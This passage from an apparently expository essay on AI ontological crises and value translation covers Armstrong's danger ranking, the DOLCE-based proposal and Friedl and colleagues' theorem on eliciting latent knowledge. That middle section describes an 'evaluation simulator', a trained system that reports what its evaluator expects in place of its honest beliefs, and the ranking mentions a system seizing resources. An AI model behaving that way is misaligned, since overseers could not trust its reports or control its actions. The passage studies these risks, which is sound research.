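Ngo also asks which human values will fit into much more sophisticated ontologies, and worries that few will. For example, it is hard to keep opposing betting after concluding that every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet. One reply is that people kept valuing each other after learning that bodies are made of atoms, and that perhaps a real value is by definition one that survives such discoveries. This definition guarantees that real values are stable, but the fourth warden still has to find out which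 of the old values were real.

Researchers have classified changes of ontology in two rather different ways. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, considers how old concepts relate to new ones, moving from simple reduction to multiple realizability, where several different arrangements can realise the same old property, and then to incommensurability, where the two ontologies lack a common measure. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, starts from the consequences, and ranks what might happen to an AI system whose utility function doesn't carry over properly:

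| Result of the crisis | Danger |
|---|---|
| The system can no longer make sense of the world | None, but very unlikely |
| Its utility function is scrambled, and it cannot influence the result | Low |
| Its utility function is scrambled, but it can influence the result | Very high, though people might notice |
| It has the old utility function plus a lot of noise | Highest, because the change is hard to notice |
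| It has the old utility function plus a little noise | High, though some safety precautions may survive |

On this ranking, a partly correct translation can be more dangerous than a plainly wrong one, because it is more likely to pass inspection. The low rating in the second row holds only if the system truly cannot influence its utility, because a system that thinks it has even a tiny chance of doing so might seize resources to try.

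Armstrong's example is a system that maximises pleasure over time and then discovers relativity. At 87% of the speed of light, a traveller's clock runs at half the rate of clocks on Earth, so a traveller who is happy for 80 years by their own clock is happy for 160 years by Earth's. A system that counts Earth years would have reason to launch happy people at enormous speeds. One that counts the years people experience before some fixed date on Earth would have reason to stop them from moving, since travel at that speed halves the total. At everyday speeds the two measures are practically identical, so nothing in the system's earlier experience favours either one. *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticises this literature because most of its examples have a moderately obvious resolution, and describes a scenario its author would not know how to resolve.

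If a translation has to lose something, somebody must decide what to keep. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) holds that, in general, no map between two subjects' world models preserves every feature. It aims for each subject to be able to process the other's representations within its own model, which is a weaker goal than agreement.

*Constituting What Counts*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes that people choose the endurants and machines infer the perdurants that involve them. The terms come from DOLCE, a formal ontology. Endurants persist through time as whole objects, while perdurants unfold over time, so an animal is an endurant and its recovery is a perdurant. The proposal gives people this role because they are accountable and have a stake in the situation, not because it assumes machines are incapable of choosing objects.

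The proposal would work well for the second warden, because the first animal would stay in the machine's model as an object whether or not it helped with prediction. It would help the third warden less, because a sedation is a perdurant and the machine might leave it out. The proposal also doesn't protect against people's mistakes. A ghost is an endurant, so a warden who believed in ghosts would put them on the list, and the machine would have to reason about things that don't exist.

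### Checking what nobody can observe

Suppose a counterpart exists, and an AI system claims to have found it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study a closely related problem, how to train a system to report its beliefs about variables its developers cannot observe. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for decisions and utilities. The system observes some variables, receives a question about another, and answers with a value. The answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable value under the system's own model. An honest system can therefore be wrong. But under certain conditions, if the system is capable enough and its observations settle the question, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

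Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee an honest system, because the reward has to come from an evaluator, who can only compare the answers with their own best guess. Suppose a system sees an animal's blood tests and has to say whether the animal is healthy, while a vet judges its answers by looking at the animal's coat. Every illness in the training data dulls the coat, so the vet is always right. An honest system gets full reward, but so does a system that predicts what the vet will say. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind an evaluation simulator. If a new disease later shows up in the blood but leaves the coat glossy, the honest system will report that the animal is ill, while the simulator will call it healthy and the vet will agree with the simulator.

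Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes, but only outside the training distributions, and that the training strategy does not distinguish between systems that perform optimally in training. Such a strategy may then produce the simulator instead of an honest system. The proof compares two utility functions, one that rewards the most probable answer and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The same policies are optimal for both in training, but outside training the two functions reward different answers wherever the evaluator errs.

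A companion theorem covers evaluators who already make mistakes in training. If 5% of the training animals had the new disease, an honest system would match the vet's verdict 95% of the time and a simulator would match it every time, so every optimal system would be a simulator. The theorem applies only if the system can learn to predict the mistakes. If the vet made random mistakes on 5% of the animals, honesty would still earn the highest expected reward.

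The word "impossibility" can mislead, because the main theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely this is. The result also depends heavily on the indifference assumption. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and if they favoured honest systems, the theorem would not apply. But developers would need some reason to believe this other than the system's answers in training. The companion theorem has narrower conditions. It applies to almost all problems with a single decision and a single utility, provided that the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities and that the decision affects nothing except the utility. A system that answers questions can meet the last condition, but one that treats animals does not.

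Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but their assumptions indicate where to look for one:

- An evaluator who never errs would remove the problem. Better instruments help with this, as when Johann Galle's telescope let him observe Neptune in 1846, after other astronomers had inferred its position from the orbit of Uranus. It is unlikely, though, that every fact of interest will become observable.
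- A training strategy could prefer honest systems to simulators for some reason other than their answers.
- Interpretability methods could provide feedback on what the system represents internally, so that the reward no longer depends on behaviour alone.

The third option runs into the earlier difficulty with unrestricted maps, which can find almost any variable in a network, even an untrained one.

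Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system share the same variables and language, so their result shows that checking is hard even when there is nothing to translate. This makes the result more worrying for value translation than it first appears. If we drop the shared variables and language, we can replace the two kinds of system with two candidate maps. One sends "healthy" to the animal's actual health, and the other sends it to whatever would convince the vet. If the vet is right in every case that anyone can check, both maps pass every test. The natural latent guarantee could rule out the second map without case-by-case testing, but someone would still have to confirm that its conditions hold. It also works only for things that leave enough traces in shared observations, and a sedation that leaves no trace gives us nothing to check a map against.

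Friedl and colleagues ask, but don't settle, what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the system's model. A system without a variable for ghosts has no most probable value to report when asked whether the ancestors are happy, so their definition of honesty doesn't apply.

Demski suggests a different standard, under which a person must have good reason to believe that an AI system's estimates track the truth. The system need not share the person's model or agree with their estimates. People already trust experts this way. Someone might reasonably trust a leading psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed a friend is more than their own. This standard would allow a system to know more than the people it serves. But a record of correct answers in checkable cases would not meet it, because a simulator has the same record. The trust would have to rest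 partly on knowledge of how the system works.

### Missing mathematics, or a choice about values?

Some of these problems look like gaps in the mathematics. We lack a general method for detecting when no counterpart exists, a theory of how to locate one model's inputs and outputs inside another, a definition of honesty for agents with different variables, and a bound on how wrong a translation can be where nobody can check it. Others look like choices about values. We can use mathematics to state the warden's four options exactly and calculate what follows from each, but the calculations don't determine which one to choose.

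A rough test is to ask whether a question would remain open if we had complete copies of both models, all the facts about the world, and unlimited computing power. We could then find out which animal wears the collar and whether the system is simulating the vet. We would still not know what the warden should do with the calf, or whether to count happy years by Earth's clocks or the traveller's. In both cases, several utility functions fit everything the old model implied, and no further fact would favour one of them.

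The first of two good objections to this division is that the choices may be less free than they look. Ngo points out that some reformulations are plainly unreasonable, such as pretending to have the old ontology and acting on the old values. Results in probability and decision theory already limit what counts as rational, and better ontologies might narrow the options further. But Ngo is more optimistic about convergence on standards of rationality than on moral values, and those standards are stated in an ontology that may change. Convergence would also have to be very strong to settle the calf case, since all four of the warden's responses are consistent.

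The second objection is that the mathematics is not neutral. Demski argues that people have their own views on how to handle a broken concept, so a general method for matching models shouldn't impose an answer. Even looking for the closest map is a choice about values, and for the warden it probably means slaughtering the calf. This objection seems correct. A method that detects a missing counterpart should therefore stop and present the options, because applying any default would mean choosing one of the four responses for the warden. If the warden has settled views about how to revise their values, a system could learn those views. If the warden has no such views, or doesn't trust them, there is nothing yet for a translation to preserve, and the warden has to work out what to value.
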